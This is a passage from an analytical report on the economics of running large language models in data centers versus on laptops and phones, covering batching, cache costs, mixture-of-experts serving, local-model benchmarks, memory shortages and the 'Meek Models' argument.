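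His central prediction was wrong. Synergy Research Group's *Microsoft, Google and IBM Public Cloud Surge* (2017) estimates that companies spent well over $9 billion on cloud infrastructure in the last quarter of 2016. Haranas's *Cloud Market Share Q3* (2026), which uses the same firm's data, reports that they spent $168 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 55% more than a year earlier. Spending is an imperfect measure of computation, but capacity has grown too, and Synergy expects hyperscalers to have fourteen times as much of it in 2031 as in 2018.

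Levine was right that cars would interpret their own sensor data, and Boldstart's *Computing is shifting from the cloud to the edge* calls the talk prescient for that reason. The prediction was not very risky, though. When he repeated it a couple of years later, a cloud company's president remarked in CRN's *Cloud's Relevance To Recede As Edge Devices Take Over* that Teslas were already making such decisions. Levine was also right that machine learning training would stay centralized, but he did not foresee how much demand for data centers AI would create. It is unclear whether all the world's devices now do more computing than the cloud, because Synergy counts only data centers.

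Steering a car was new work, and doing it in the car took nothing away from the data centers, so it was a mistake to treat computing as a fixed amount of work that moves back and forth between data centers and personal devices. The argument from delay was sound, but it covers only tasks in which a fraction of a second matters, and someone reading search results can wait that long. The thousandfold price advantage of personal hardware mattered least. Billions of phones have spare processing power for most of the day, but hardly anyone sends them work, because the data is elsewhere and the owners want their batteries for themselves. Cheap hardware was not enough by itself to move work out of data centers. Cars took on computing because steering could not wait for a distant server, and Dropbox and 37signals left Amazon's cloud because their demand was steady enough to make owning servers cheaper.

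## Serving a trillion-parameter model from a data center

Cloud companies saved money by keeping ordinary servers busy. A data center that runs a large language model saves money the same way, and saves even more by sharing each reading of the weights among many users. This second saving depends on the model, the length of the conversation and how many people use the model at once.

### Reading the prompt, then writing the answer

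When a user pastes in a long document and asks for a summary, the chips first process all the tokens of the request together, in a step called prefill. For each token, the model computes numbers called keys and values, which it uses when processing later tokens. The chips store these numbers in memory as the key-value (KV) cache, so the model doesn't have to process the whole document again for each token it generates.

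In the next phase, decode, the model writes the answer one token at a time because each token depends on the ones before it. Each step rereads the weights and the user's whole cache, because the small, fast memory next to the arithmetic circuits holds only a tiny fraction of a large model.

Decode for a single user leaves nearly all of a chip's arithmetic capacity unused. Each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, so if a weight occupies half a byte, the chip does four operations for every byte it reads. *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (Yuan and Long, 2026) calculates that Nvidia's H100, a common data center chip, can do about 591 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. With one user, it therefore uses less than 1% of its arithmetic capacity and spends the rest of the time waiting for memory. Prefill avoids this because the chip can apply each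 weight it reads to thousands of prompt tokens. Decode can get the same benefit through batching, which means processing different users' requests together. If 148 users each need their next token, the chip can read each weight once, use it 148 times, and keep its arithmetic circuits fully occupied.

In Epoch AI's simplified model, each stage takes as long as its computation or its data movement, whichever is longer. The two can overlap because a chip can fetch the next layer's weights while computing with the current ones.

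### One user or 870 on the same rack

Epoch AI applies the rule to Kimi K2.6, an earlier Moonshot model with a trillion weights, on a rack of 72 linked Nvidia GB200 chips. At half a byte each, the weights take up 500 gigabytes. The rack's memory can deliver 576 terabytes a second, so one pass through the weights takes 500 GB ÷ 576 TB/s, or 0.87 milliseconds. Generating a 1,000-token answer to an 8,000-token prompt takes a thousand passes, or 0.87 seconds. Serving one user at a time, the entire rack produces about 1,150 tokens a second.

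Other users can share those thousand passes. Each one adds only about 0.5 milliseconds of data movement over the whole answer, to read a cache of about 280 megabytes on every pass, and about 1.5 milliseconds of computing, mostly to process the prompt. The rack can overlap the two by computing the next group's prompts while it waits on memory for the current group's answers. A full round for *B* users therefore takes 1.5*B* milliseconds or 869 + 0.5*B* milliseconds, whichever is longer. The two are equal at about 870 users.

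| Users at once | Time for a round | Tokens per second, whole rack | Tokens per second, each user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 s | 1,150 | 1,150 |
| 100 | 0.92 s | 109,000 | 1,090 |
| 870 | 1.3 s | 667,000 | 770 |
| 2,000 | 3.0 s | 667,000 | 330 |

Going from one user to 870 multiplies the rack's output by 580, while each person's answer arrives only a third more slowly. Beyond that point, the arithmetic circuits are fully used, and additional users slow everyone's answers without increasing the rack's output.

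Real hardware falls short of these figures. Epoch AI compared its formula with 111 test runs from a public collection kept by the research firm SemiAnalysis. The runs used Kimi K2.5, which appears to have the same basic design. The formula fit best when it assumed that the chips reached 65% of their advertised arithmetic speed and 30% of their advertised memory bandwidth, and that each pass lost another 5 milliseconds to communication and scheduling. That delay alone would limit a single user to 200 passes a second.

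Providers avoid part of this delay with speculative decoding. A small model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single pass. This can triple decoding speed when memory is the limit.

The corrections lowered Epoch AI's estimate for the rack from a little over 600,000 tokens a second to about 400,000. The lower figure is an extrapolation, since the largest systems tested were much smaller than a full rack. The uncorrected formula overestimated throughput by a factor of five on average, but its error was smallest for the busiest systems, so the corrections do little to weaken the case for sharing.

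### Long conversations

Users share the weights, but each has a separate cache. At 128,000 tokens, a length that coding sessions easily reach, a K2.6 user's cache takes up about 4 gigabytes. Reading the caches of 120 such users takes as long as reading the entire model, and beyond that point adding users improves the rack's efficiency relatively little. Long prompts also need more arithmetic, because the model compares each token with all the earlier ones. Epoch AI estimates that all the GB200 and GB300 chips in the world at the end of 2025 could have produced 20 billion K2.6 tokens a second in reply to 8,000-token prompts, but only 500 million in reply to 128,000-token prompts.

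The cost of long conversations depends heavily on the model's design. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, uses the example of Mistral Large 2, which has 123 billion weights and stores about 360 kilobytes of cache for every token of the conversation. After 100,000 tokens, the chips have to read 36 gigabytes of cache to write one more. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, that reading alone costs about $6 per million tokens written, however many people share the chips. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 compresses its cache to about a sixth of that size per token, and K2.6 uses the same method.

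Caches can also fill the memory. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) describes systems that run out of memory while their arithmetic capacity and bandwidth are both partly idle. According to SemiAnalysis, operators respond by moving caches to cheaper memory or solid-state drives. The problem is most severe with AI agents, which work through a task in many steps. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, notes that the output of an agent's tools lengthens the conversation, while the model may write only a few hundred tokens before the same long text comes back for the next step. A server that has kept the cache can skip most of the prefill. Epoch AI treated every request as a single exchange, so its figure for long prompts is probably too low for agents on a well-run system.

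Artificial Analysis also measures how many agents a system can serve per megawatt if each gets at least 20 tokens a second. Forkast reports 91,507 for a rack of 72 GB300 chips, around twenty times the result for the older H200, and 3,551 for a server with eight AMD chips. The systems differ in chip generation and quality of tuning as well as size (AMD did not submit its own entry), so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. Still, it suggests that large systems keep their advantage in long conversations. Sharing the weights saves less in that case, but a large system has more room for caches.

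### Why mixture-of-experts models need a bigger crowd

K2.6 is a mixture-of-experts model, as most leading open-weight models now are. These models consist largely of separate blocks called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. K2.6 uses 32 billion of its trillion weights for any one token, which greatly reduces the arithmetic. But the next token may use different experts, so all trillion weights have to stay in memory.

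The design also reduces the number of users each expert serves at once. DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights, sends each token to 8 of 256 experts, so the average expert serves only one of every 32 users waiting for a token. Yuan and Long conclude that an H100 would need about 4,700 users at once, instead of 148, to keep its arithmetic units busy with R1. A server with eight H100s can hold the caches of only about 2,200 users with 32,000-token conversations, so it cannot reach that number.

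Small groups gain little from sharing a model. One R1 user needs 18.5 gigabytes of weights per token. With two users, the figure falls only to 14.5 gigabytes each, because their tokens mostly go to different experts.

Epoch AI's threshold of 870 users for a whole rack is lower than the thousands Yuan and Long call for because Epoch AI includes the work of reading new prompts, which uses otherwise idle computing capacity. Yuan and Long count only decode.

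The remedy is to spread the experts over many chips, so that each chip holds only a few and receives tokens for them from thousands of users. According to Yuan and Long, DeepSeek's own service divides the experts among 144 chips, about two per chip, and uses 20–25% of the chips' arithmetic capacity. An eight-chip server running R1 uses about 0.6%.

### What a token costs at different sizes

Yuan and Long convert these differences into prices by spreading the cost of the hardware over two years of continuous use and adding electricity at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. A server with eight H100s costs $350,000, or $21 an hour with electricity. It can serve sixteen R1 users at 17 tokens a second each, or about a million tokens an hour in total, so a million tokens cost about $21. With a hundred users, a million tokens cost $9.41, but each user gets only 6 tokens a second, which is slower than most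 people read. A cluster of 96 H100s costs twelve times as much per hour but produces almost a thousand times as many tokens, which lowers the cost of a million tokens to $0.26.

DeepSeek's service supports the low figure. The 96-chip cluster uses about 21% of its arithmetic capacity, which is within the range DeepSeek reaches with 144 chips, so a large commercial service can evidently run this efficiently.

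The high figure is less certain. A formula in Erdil's paper implies that with sixteen users, each pass uses around 40% of R1's experts, or some 140 gigabytes of weights. Eight H100s can read that in about 5 milliseconds, which would allow 3,000 tokens a second before overhead, and roughly 700 with Epoch AI's corrections. The server that Yuan and Long cite produced 270 tokens a second. This is only a rough check, since Epoch AI fitted its corrections to other systems, but it suggests that better software could cut the small server's cost to about $8. The cluster would then be thirty times cheaper instead of eighty.

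The price also depends on speed. A provider can answer faster by dividing the model among more chips, so that each has less to read, but the chips must then exchange results at every layer, which takes time. Erdil finds that for short conversations this delay limits how fast a large service can respond more than memory bandwidth does. Providers can also answer faster by serving fewer people at once, but this raises the cost of each token.

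To estimate where on this scale a provider would settle, Erdil assumed that customers value speed very highly, which fits the market prices he observed. In his model, DeepSeek-V3 runs on 54 H100s and serves 247 users, giving each 116 tokens a second at a cost of $1.10 per million tokens. This result is theoretical, but it shows that fast service can cost several times as much as the cheapest service and still cost far less than service from a small server.

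A cluster gets most of the savings from batching well before it reaches the size of the largest data centers. Yuan and Long estimate a cost of $0.20 to $0.30 per million tokens for clusters of 96 to 320 chips. A 96-chip cluster would cost about $4 million, which many companies could afford. Finding enough users is harder, because keeping the 96 chips full would require about 13,000 people waiting for answers at the same moment, each receiving 20 tokens a second. But the cluster's tokens would still cost less than the small server's unless it was almost 99% empty. Batching therefore explains why an office pays more than a data center to run the same model, but it gives a giant data center little advantage over a medium-sized one. This is why many independent hosts can compete to serve the same open-weight model.

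Energy use follows a similar pattern. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (Yang and Armour, 2026) tested 86 models on six kinds of machine, from a desktop graphics card to an eight-chip server, all kept fully loaded with requests. Under those conditions, moving a model to different hardware changed its energy use by a factor of about 0.5 to 2.2, much less than an eightyfold cost gap might suggest. Batching saves energy because a chip's power draw rises much more slowly than its output, until the caches run out of room. A desktop machine can therefore be reasonably efficient when it serves many users at once, but it usually has only one.

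### Chips built for few users

All of this assumes chips with far more arithmetic capacity than decoding for one user can use. A chip with less arithmetic capacity and more memory would waste less when serving few users, and could in principle make a small server nearly as economical as a large cluster.

Yuan and Long argue that the HTX-301, from the Taiwanese company Skymizer, already fits this description. It uses ordinary computer memory and an old, inexpensive manufacturing process, so it avoids the high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging that limit the supply of Nvidia's chips. A card with eight HTX-301 chips and 512 gigabytes of memory can hold all of R1 at half a byte per weight.

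| System running DeepSeek-R1 | Users at once | Hardware cost | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| One eight-chip HTX-301 card | 1 | $19,000 | $20 |
| One HTX-301 server | 2 | $28,000 | $12 |
| Eight HTX-301 servers | 16 | $224,000 | $12 |
| Eight H100s | 16 | $350,000 | $21 |
| Ninety-six H100s | Thousands | About $4 million | $0.26 |

The HTX-301's cost curve is flat from the two-user server upward, so a buyer can start small and pay no more per token than someone who buys eight times as much. But the curve sits at $12, 46 times the cost on the large cluster. The HTX-301 is also slow, giving each user of the server 20.3 tokens a second and the lone user of a single card about 16.

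The comparison is also more favorable to Skymizer than it should be. Yuan works for a company called ByteFuture, and the paper acknowledges help from Skymizer's chief executive and its head of product management with the cards' specifications and parts prices. The HTX-301 prices are estimated build costs, only about 6% above the cost of the parts, while the price of the H100 server includes Nvidia's profit.

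The table also leaves out prefill, which needs the arithmetic speed that the HTX-301 gives up. An 8,000-token prompt takes nearly 600 trillion operations on R1, and the eight-chip card can do about 29 trillion a second. At best, its owner would wait 20 seconds for the first word of the answer. Yuan and Long suggest pairing the cards with a conventional AI chip that reads the prompts, but the $19,000 does not include one.

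Two other designs can serve a few users at extremely high speed because they put all the memory on the same silicon as the arithmetic. Groq's chip needs only about two users to keep it busy, and Cerebras's needs one. But each Groq chip holds just 230 megabytes, so running R1 would take around 1,700 of them. On Cerebras's wafer-sized processors, it would take nine. Hardly anyone would buy that much hardware for personal use.

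A specialized chip could still change the economics if it kept the HTX-301's flat curve but lowered it by a factor of ten or more. For now, the best reasons to buy an HTX-301 are that it has a low entry price, uses parts that AI companies are not competing for, and lets the buyer keep a large model on the premises.

### Supply and demand

The price of hosted AI also depends on whether data centers can keep up with demand. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size was growing 3.4-fold a year, while demand for tokens was growing about tenfold. At those rates, the ratio of demand to supply nearly triples every year.

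Later estimates of supply growth are somewhat higher, though still less than half of tenfold. In *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, Li (2026) introduced an index that accounts for memory and the links between chips as well as arithmetic. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li combined the index with chip sales and found that capacity for running agents had grown 4.6-fold, while arithmetic capacity had grown 2.6-fold. New chips have evidently improved most in the areas that had been limiting inference.

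The tenfold figure is the weaker half of the comparison. It comes from tokens that Google and other companies processed, which were limited by the capacity of their chips. Much of the growth must therefore have come from smaller and more efficient models, which generate more tokens on the same hardware, so the tenfold figure does not show that demand for a trillion-parameter model is growing that fast.

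Epoch AI also estimated that if every software engineer who uses AI daily used it as much as staff at Meta or Apple reportedly do, they would together need between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second. The chips in Epoch AI's supply estimate could easily meet that demand for short prompts, but perhaps not for the long ones that coding agents send. Anthropic had by then cut its customers' allowances at peak hours, which suggests that at least one company was short of capacity.

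Spending has kept rising since. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, on track to quadruple each year. But the chip rental market has weakened. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a "sudden overhang of supply", and Parekh (2026), in *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine*, reports at the end of November that Anthropic was returning rented chips and that SpaceX had cut its rents. These falling rents show that it isn't safe to assume a shortage, though a few weeks of data can't settle a question about the next decade.

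In a shortage, providers would ration their largest models or charge more for them, which would give ordinary users a reason to accept smaller ones, including some they could run themselves. However, the same shortage can also make memory for personal machines more expensive. In a glut, the hosted service would get cheaper, and running a model at home would have to compete with a price that is already very low.

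## Running a capable model on a laptop

A laptop usually serves one person, so each read of the model's weights from memory serves only that person's requests. The laptop can still be useful if it holds a good enough model and generates text at a comfortable speed. Both depend mainly on memory. Its capacity determines which models fit, and its bandwidth limits how fast they generate text.

### Making a model fit

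A model's size is the number of weights times the bytes per weight. At two bytes per weight, a common format for new models, 32 billion weights take up 64 GB, which is more memory than most laptops have. At four bits (half a byte) per weight, they take up 16 GB. Four bits can represent only sixteen values, so the software also stores a scaling factor for each small group of weights, but the model still loses some accuracy.

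*Intelligence per Watt*, first posted by Jon Saad-Falcon and colleagues in November 2025, measured this loss on eight models. Accuracy fell by about 2.5 percentage points from 16 bits to 8, and by about as much again from 8 to 4. On one set of graduate-level questions, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, with 14 billion weights, scored 54.5% at 16 bits and 49% at 4 bits. The 4-billion-weight model in the same series scored nearly the same at 16 bits, 48.5%, but it needs 8 GB of memory, while the larger model at 4 bits needs 7 GB. On a laptop with limited memory, a larger model at low precision therefore usually does at least as well as a smaller one at full precision.

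Small models have also become better for their size, partly because developers train them on the outputs of larger ones, a method called distillation. In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-weight Qwen model from Alibaba on answers from DeepSeek's R1, which is twenty times larger. In Epoch AI's data, the distilled model scored 62% on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, while Alibaba's own version scored 47%. On MMLU-Pro, which covers more subjects, the gain was smaller, from 70% to 74%. Distillation may transfer a large model's way of reasoning better than its knowledge of facts.

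The memory also has to be available to the chip that runs the model. In a typical gaming computer, the graphics chip runs models much faster than the main processor, but it has its own memory, and even Nvidia's RTX 5090 card has only 32 GB. Apple's computers let both processors share one pool of memory, called unified memory. So do the RTX Spark laptops that Nvidia announced in June 2026, which Yuan and Long list with 128 GB. Largely because of such designs, the most memory available to a consumer AI chip grew about 126-fold between 2012 and 2025, according to *Intelligence per Watt*.

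### The speed limit

To generate a token, a machine has to read every weight that the token uses. Its top speed for a single user is therefore its memory bandwidth divided by the bytes it reads per token. An Apple M4 Max chip can read 546 GB a second, so with a 16 GB model that uses all its weights for every token, it can generate at most about 34 tokens a second (546 ÷ 16).

A mixture-of-experts model can run much faster. Qwen3-30B-A3B has about 30 billion weights, so it needs nearly as much memory as the 32-billion-weight model, but it uses only 3 billion weights for each token. The table shows the limits for three models at half a byte per weight.

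| Device | Memory | Bandwidth | 4 billion weights | 30 billion, 3 billion used | 32 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone 16 Pro | 8 GB | 60 GB/s | 30 tokens/s | Does not fit | Does not fit |
| RTX Spark laptop | 128 GB | About 300 GB/s | 150 | 200 | 19 |
| Apple M4 Max | 128 GB | 546 GB/s | 270 | 360 | 34 |
| RTX 5090 card | 32 GB | About 1,790 GB/s | 900 | 1,200 | 110 |

Real machines are slower, and long conversations slow them further because the machine also has to read the cache. But differences in speed between devices follow bandwidth fairly closely. In *Intelligence per Watt*, the same 4-billion-weight model took 3.5 seconds per question on the M4 Max and 36.8 seconds on the phone, or 10.5 times as long. The M4 Max has 9 times the phone's bandwidth.

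Mixture-of-experts models suit a personal machine with plenty of memory, though the same design makes them awkward for small servers. The machine has to store all the experts but runs only a few of them for each token, which shortens the owner's wait.

### How many questions a local model can answer

The main experiment in *Intelligence per Watt* tested how much of the work people now send to data centers could run on their own machines. The researchers collected about a million questions. Half were real prompts that people had typed into ChatGPT, nearly all the rest were reasoning problems, and about 38,000 were exam-style questions. They gave the questions to more than twenty local models, defined as those that use at most 20 billion weights per token, and measured speed and power on eight kinds of AI chip.

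Reasoning problems and exam questions had known answers. For the ChatGPT prompts, another language model compared each local answer with one from Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, and the local model passed if its answer was at least as good.

The best single model was GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, which answered 71.3% of questions correctly. The best local model of 2023 had answered 23.2% correctly, and the researchers' choice for 2024 had answered 48.7%. The paper's headline figure of 88.7% is higher because it counts a question as answered if any of the twenty-odd models got it right.

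A user could get 88.7% only by knowing in advance which model would answer each question correctly, so the relevant figure for someone who installs one model is 71.3%. The 88.7% figure also rises with the number of attempts. MMLU-Pro, one of the exam sets, offers ten choices per question, so twenty models guessing independently at random would include a correct answer 88% of the time. The models in the study did far better than guessing and tended to fail on the same questions, so luck explains much less of their score than this example might suggest. Still, the local collection beat the best of three leading commercial models on three of the four question sets, which the researchers attribute to having more models to choose from.

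Even GPT-OSS-120B requires an unusual machine. It needs about 60 GB of memory at half a byte per weight, and the researchers ran it on a desktop Mac with 128 GB. Among models that would fit easily on a 32 GB laptop, GPT-OSS-20B averaged 67% across the four question sets and Qwen3-14B averaged about 60%.

The chat results are weak evidence of how close local models are to the frontier. GPT-OSS-120B passed on 89% of the chat prompts, while GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, passed on 82%. The smaller model probably scored higher because many of the prompts were easy enough that several models gave good answers, and the judge's preferences decided the rest. On the reasoning problems with known answers, GPT-5 scored 83% and GPT-OSS-120B 65%.

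Most of the study also used single questions, in English and no longer than 32,000 characters. A small check used 245 multi-step tasks that required tools. A compressed model on the Mac did almost as well as the same model on a server with eight H100 chips (37.5% against 39.7% on one set, 14.2% against 16.4% on the other), but took about eleven times as long. This suggests that running a model on a good personal machine lowers its accuracy only slightly on such tasks. The check did not compare the local model with the best hosted one, which is the choice users face.

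### Energy, and sending only hard questions away

The metric in the paper's title is accuracy divided by the chip's power draw. It improved 5.3-fold between 2023 and 2025, about 3.1-fold from better models and 1.7-fold from better chips. Nvidia's B200 data center chip had 1.4 times the accuracy per watt of the M4 Max when running the same model. It also finished sooner, so its accuracy per joule was 1.6 to 2.3 times as high. A more specialized data center chip from SambaNova had 6.5 to 7.4 times the M4 Max's accuracy per joule.

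Those comparisons are for one user per chip. When the B200 serves 64 users, its accuracy per joule is around thirty times the Mac's, for both a small model and GPT-OSS-120B. That happens to match Goedecke's estimate of how much more resource-intensive it is to run a model at home.

The Mac's power figures look doubtful, however. Its accuracy divided by its accuracy per watt comes to about 353 watts for every size of Qwen3 model. Elsewhere the paper lists 145 watts as the lowest power rating among its main machines, and this seems to be the Mac's. If the Mac drew 145 watts, its accuracy per watt would be higher than the B200's, but a B200 with 64 users would still use less than a tenth as much energy per correct answer as the Mac.

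The researchers then simulated a day of 80.2 million questions. For each question, a program called a router chose between four small models on a Mac and Qwen3-235B in a data center. A perfect router, which used a small model whenever one could answer the question, kept 80.7% of the questions local. Compared with sending everything to the large model, it saved 80% of the energy, 77% of the computation and 74% of the cost. A router that was right 80% of the time saved 64% of the energy, 62% of the computation and 59% of the cost.

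The researchers acknowledge that these savings come mainly from using smaller models. A hosting company could run the same small models in its own data center, send them the easy questions, process those questions in batches, and save even more. The cost figures also exclude the cost of owning a Mac. They are based on what hosting companies charged for each model, and the smallest model was free.

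The imperfect router also makes only one kind of mistake, sending easy questions to the data center unnecessarily. Its savings are almost exactly 80% of the perfect router's, as they would be if it sent a fifth of the easy questions there. A real router would also sometimes keep a hard question on the device, and the user would get a wrong answer unless something caught the error. Routing is a good way to reduce the load on data centers, but it requires recognizing hard questions with little computation, and users still depend on a hosted model to answer them.

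### How far a gaming card trails the frontier

Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that the best models an RTX 5090 graphics card could run matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. The card then cost less than $2,500. Epoch based the estimate on four measures: GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro, a combined index from Artificial Analysis, and LMArena, a site where people vote on pairs of anonymous answers. In July 2025, for example, LG's EXAONE 4.0, with 32 billion weights, scored 74% on GPQA Diamond, close to the 75% that OpenAI's o1 had reached seven months earlier.

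Epoch AI warns that the real lag may be somewhat longer, since developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks. Tencent's Hunyuan-4B, which has 4 billion weights, is a likely example from Epoch's own data. It scored 61% on GPQA Diamond, about the same as DeepSeek's distilled model with eight times as many weights, but 52% on MMLU-Pro, where the DeepSeek model scored 74%.

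A model can also fall further behind the frontier in capability while its lag in months stays the same. Suppose the length of task that frontier models can complete doubles every four months. A model that trails by six months can then handle tasks about a third as long as the frontier model can, and one that trails by a year, an eighth as long. If frontier progress speeds up, those fractions shrink.

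### The "Meek Models" argument

The lag may not matter much if large models eventually stop being noticeably better than small ones. Hans Gundlach, Jayson Lynch and Neil Thompson of MIT make this case in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*. They compare a leading developer, whose training spending grows 3.57-fold each year, with a "meek" one that never spends more than $1,000. Each year, better chips give both developers 1.4 times as much computation per dollar, and better algorithms make each unit of computation 2.8 times as effective.

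The paper measures performance by loss, which is how badly a model predicts the next token. In its main formula, loss = 1.7 + 1,070 / C^0.155, where C is the effective training computation in FLOP. No amount of computation brings the loss below 1.7. Halving the part above 1.7 takes nearly 90 times as much computation, so each further improvement takes far more computation than the last.

Putting their growth rates into the formula gives these results:

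| Years | Leader's budget | Meek model's loss above the floor | Leader's loss above the floor | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | $45,000 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 1.8 |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.10 | 0.014 | 0.09 | 7.2 |
| 15 | $200 billion | 0.035 | 0.002 | 0.03 | 19 |

The difference peaks after a little over three years and then shrinks, even though the leader is soon spending hundreds of thousands of times as much. With an older estimate of how loss falls as computation increases, it peaks after about ten years.

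The evidence that this has started is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues found that models costing between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens were rapidly catching up with the best models on MMLU-Pro. When they held the number of weights fixed instead, the gap seemed constant or growing, though the data were too sparse to settle it. The second comparison matters more for laptops, because a lower hosting price doesn't help a model fit in memory.

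Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson also co-wrote a useful reply to their own argument. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) shows that the conclusion depends on how performance is measured. If a score has a maximum, such as 100% on a test, the meek model always catches up eventually. If it has no maximum, the leader stays ahead forever unless the score grows extremely slowly with computation (more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of computation).

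The length of task that an agent can complete has no maximum. If a task takes *n* independent steps and the agent fails at each with probability *e*, it has a 50% chance of finishing when *n* is about 0.69/*e*. Halving the error rate therefore doubles the length of task it can manage. If the error rate is proportional to the loss above the floor, the table's last column shows how many times longer the leader's tasks can be. This ratio is about seven after ten years and still rising.

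The same two models can look close on a short task and far apart on a long one. If the meek model fails at 1% of steps and the leader at one-seventh of that rate, they succeed on a ten-step task 90% and 99% of the time, respectively. On a 500-step task, the meek model succeeds less than 1% of the time and the leader about half the time.

Real agents can detect and correct some of their mistakes, so the steps are not fully independent. This could help the meek model by making single errors less damaging, or help the leader if stronger models are better at catching them. Fogelson and colleagues add that leading companies may keep their best algorithms secret, which would slow everyone else, and that competition can reward even a tiny advantage. But the leader's advantage in computation lasts only while revenue pays for it.

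The outcome will probably be mixed. For some tasks, cheap models may become good enough that better ones add little. In chess, for example, any cheap smartphone can now beat the world champion, so a stronger program has almost no extra value for playing against people. Some dangerous abilities may follow the same pattern. If the harm comes from reliably guiding a novice through a known procedure, the best models will be able to do this first, but cheap ones will probably be able to later.

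### The memory shortage

Data centers compete with laptops and phones for memory chips, which has made personal machines more expensive since 2025. IDC's *PC Market Woes Continue* (2026) reports that personal computer shipments fell to 62.7 million in the third quarter of 2026, 20.1% fewer than a year earlier. The market research firm blames limited supplies and the higher prices caused by data center construction. Shipments also fell partly because sellers had stocked up early in the year to avoid price rises. IDC thinks full warehouses may lead to some discounts but expects prices to stay well above those of a year ago.

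Full-year figures smooth out that effect. IDC forecasts that PC shipments will fall 13.9% in 2026, to 255 million, according to Sina's *IDC：2026年全球PC出货量2.55亿台，同比下降13.9%* (2026). *Think PC prices are bad now?* (Hunt, 2026) reports that IDC expects a further fall of 11.2% in 2027, which would leave about 226 million, and no relief from the shortage until late 2028. IDC also forecasts steep declines in phone shipments in both years, then a slight recovery in 2028, according to TechSpot's *PC shipments are headed for their lowest level since 2005* (2026).

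For local AI, the amount of memory in each machine probably matters more than the number of machines sold. Yuan and Long report that during the shortage Apple stopped selling its Mac Studio desktop with 128, 256 or 512 GB of memory, leaving 96 GB as the maximum. *Intelligence per Watt* used the 128 GB version. GPT-OSS-120B would still fit in 96 GB, but much larger models would not. At the cheap end of the market, where Hunt says the damage is worst, buyers may have to accept less memory than they would have had two years ago.

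The shortage can also make itself worse. When people rely more on hosted models, data centers buy more memory, and a personal machine that could run a model becomes harder to afford. A slump in AI investment would weaken this effect, though Hunt's article suggests that computer sales would not rebound quickly even then. If IDC is right about 2028, the shortage will delay local AI by a few years, a serious setback but much shorter than the decade this report covers.

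### Waiting for more memory or for smaller models

Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights take up about 1.4 TB at half a byte each. A laptop with 32 GB would need 44 times as much memory to hold them. That is about five and a half doublings, or six with room for the operating system and the cache.

A 126-fold increase between 2012 and 2025 is one doubling every 1.9 years. At that pace, five and a half doublings take a little over ten years. Ordinary laptops will probably take longer, because the historical figure is for the best consumer hardware. Apple's cut from 512 GB to 96 GB also reversed nearly two and a half doublings at the top of its range.

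The other route is for developers to fit the same ability into a smaller model. Nobody has a good direct measure of how fast this happens. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* estimates from falling token prices that the effective size of model a user can run on a fixed budget grows ninefold a year. If all of that growth came from smaller models, a 44-fold reduction would take about 1.7 years. But some of it comes from cheaper chips and from techniques that make a model faster without making it smaller, so the reduction would probably take longer.

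An earlier case suggests that models can shrink quickly. Epoch AI's data list the June 2023 version of GPT-4 at 1.8 trillion weights, a number OpenAI has never confirmed. A year later, Google's Gemma 2, with 27 billion weights, or about 67 times fewer, scored slightly higher in LMArena's votes and on GPQA Diamond. But GPT-4 was an early design with a lot of room for improvement, and votes on short answers don't test everything a large model knows.

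Even if progress is three times slower than these estimates, a model with most of K3's present abilities would fit on a 32 GB laptop well before K3 itself does. The smaller model would probably lack some of K3's knowledge. Gundlach and colleagues describe models as gaining rarer abilities as they grow, and a model would presumably lose those first when it shrinks. The laptop could look up missing facts online, but then it would need an internet connection.

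### Privacy, delay and working offline

Some people will accept a weaker model if it runs on their own machine. A lawyer or doctor may be unwilling to send confidential files to another company, and with a local model they don't have to trust that company to keep its promises. This privacy advantage shrinks if hosted services can prove that they don't see their customers' data, as Apple is trying to do. It also shrinks when the task involves searching the web or sending messages.

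Speed is a weaker reason to run a model locally, since avoiding a distant server usually saves only a fraction of a second. If the device needs 37 seconds to answer, as the phone did in *Intelligence per Watt*, the user would have been better off with the server. Local models have the advantage when the output is very short or when even a small delay does harm.

Robots often meet both conditions. A robot moving at two meters a second travels 20 centimeters during a tenth-of-a-second delay, far enough to hit someone it should have avoided. It also has to stay upright when the wireless connection fails. The programs that keep it balanced and stop it before a collision therefore need to run on board, even if a hosted model would cost less.

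The speed limit restricts how large the onboard model can be. If a robot chooses an action ten times a second and each action takes ten tokens, it needs 100 tokens a second. With a bandwidth of 300 GB a second, it can read at most 3 GB per token, or 6 billion weights at half a byte each. A mixture-of-experts model could store many more weights, but it could still use only 6 billion per token.

Planning is less urgent, so a household robot can wait two seconds for a data center to work out how to clear a table, then carry out the plan with its own smaller model. A robot in a mine or on a ship may have no reliable connection and would need to run the planning model itself. Most robots with a good connection will probably split the work, so more robots would mean more computing both on the device and in data centers.

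## Kimi K3: an open-weight model too large for a home computer

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3's weights eleven days after launching the model, which let organizations with large enough servers run it themselves. Laptop owners may have to wait years for an equally capable model that fits in 32 GB of memory.

### Launch, shortage and release

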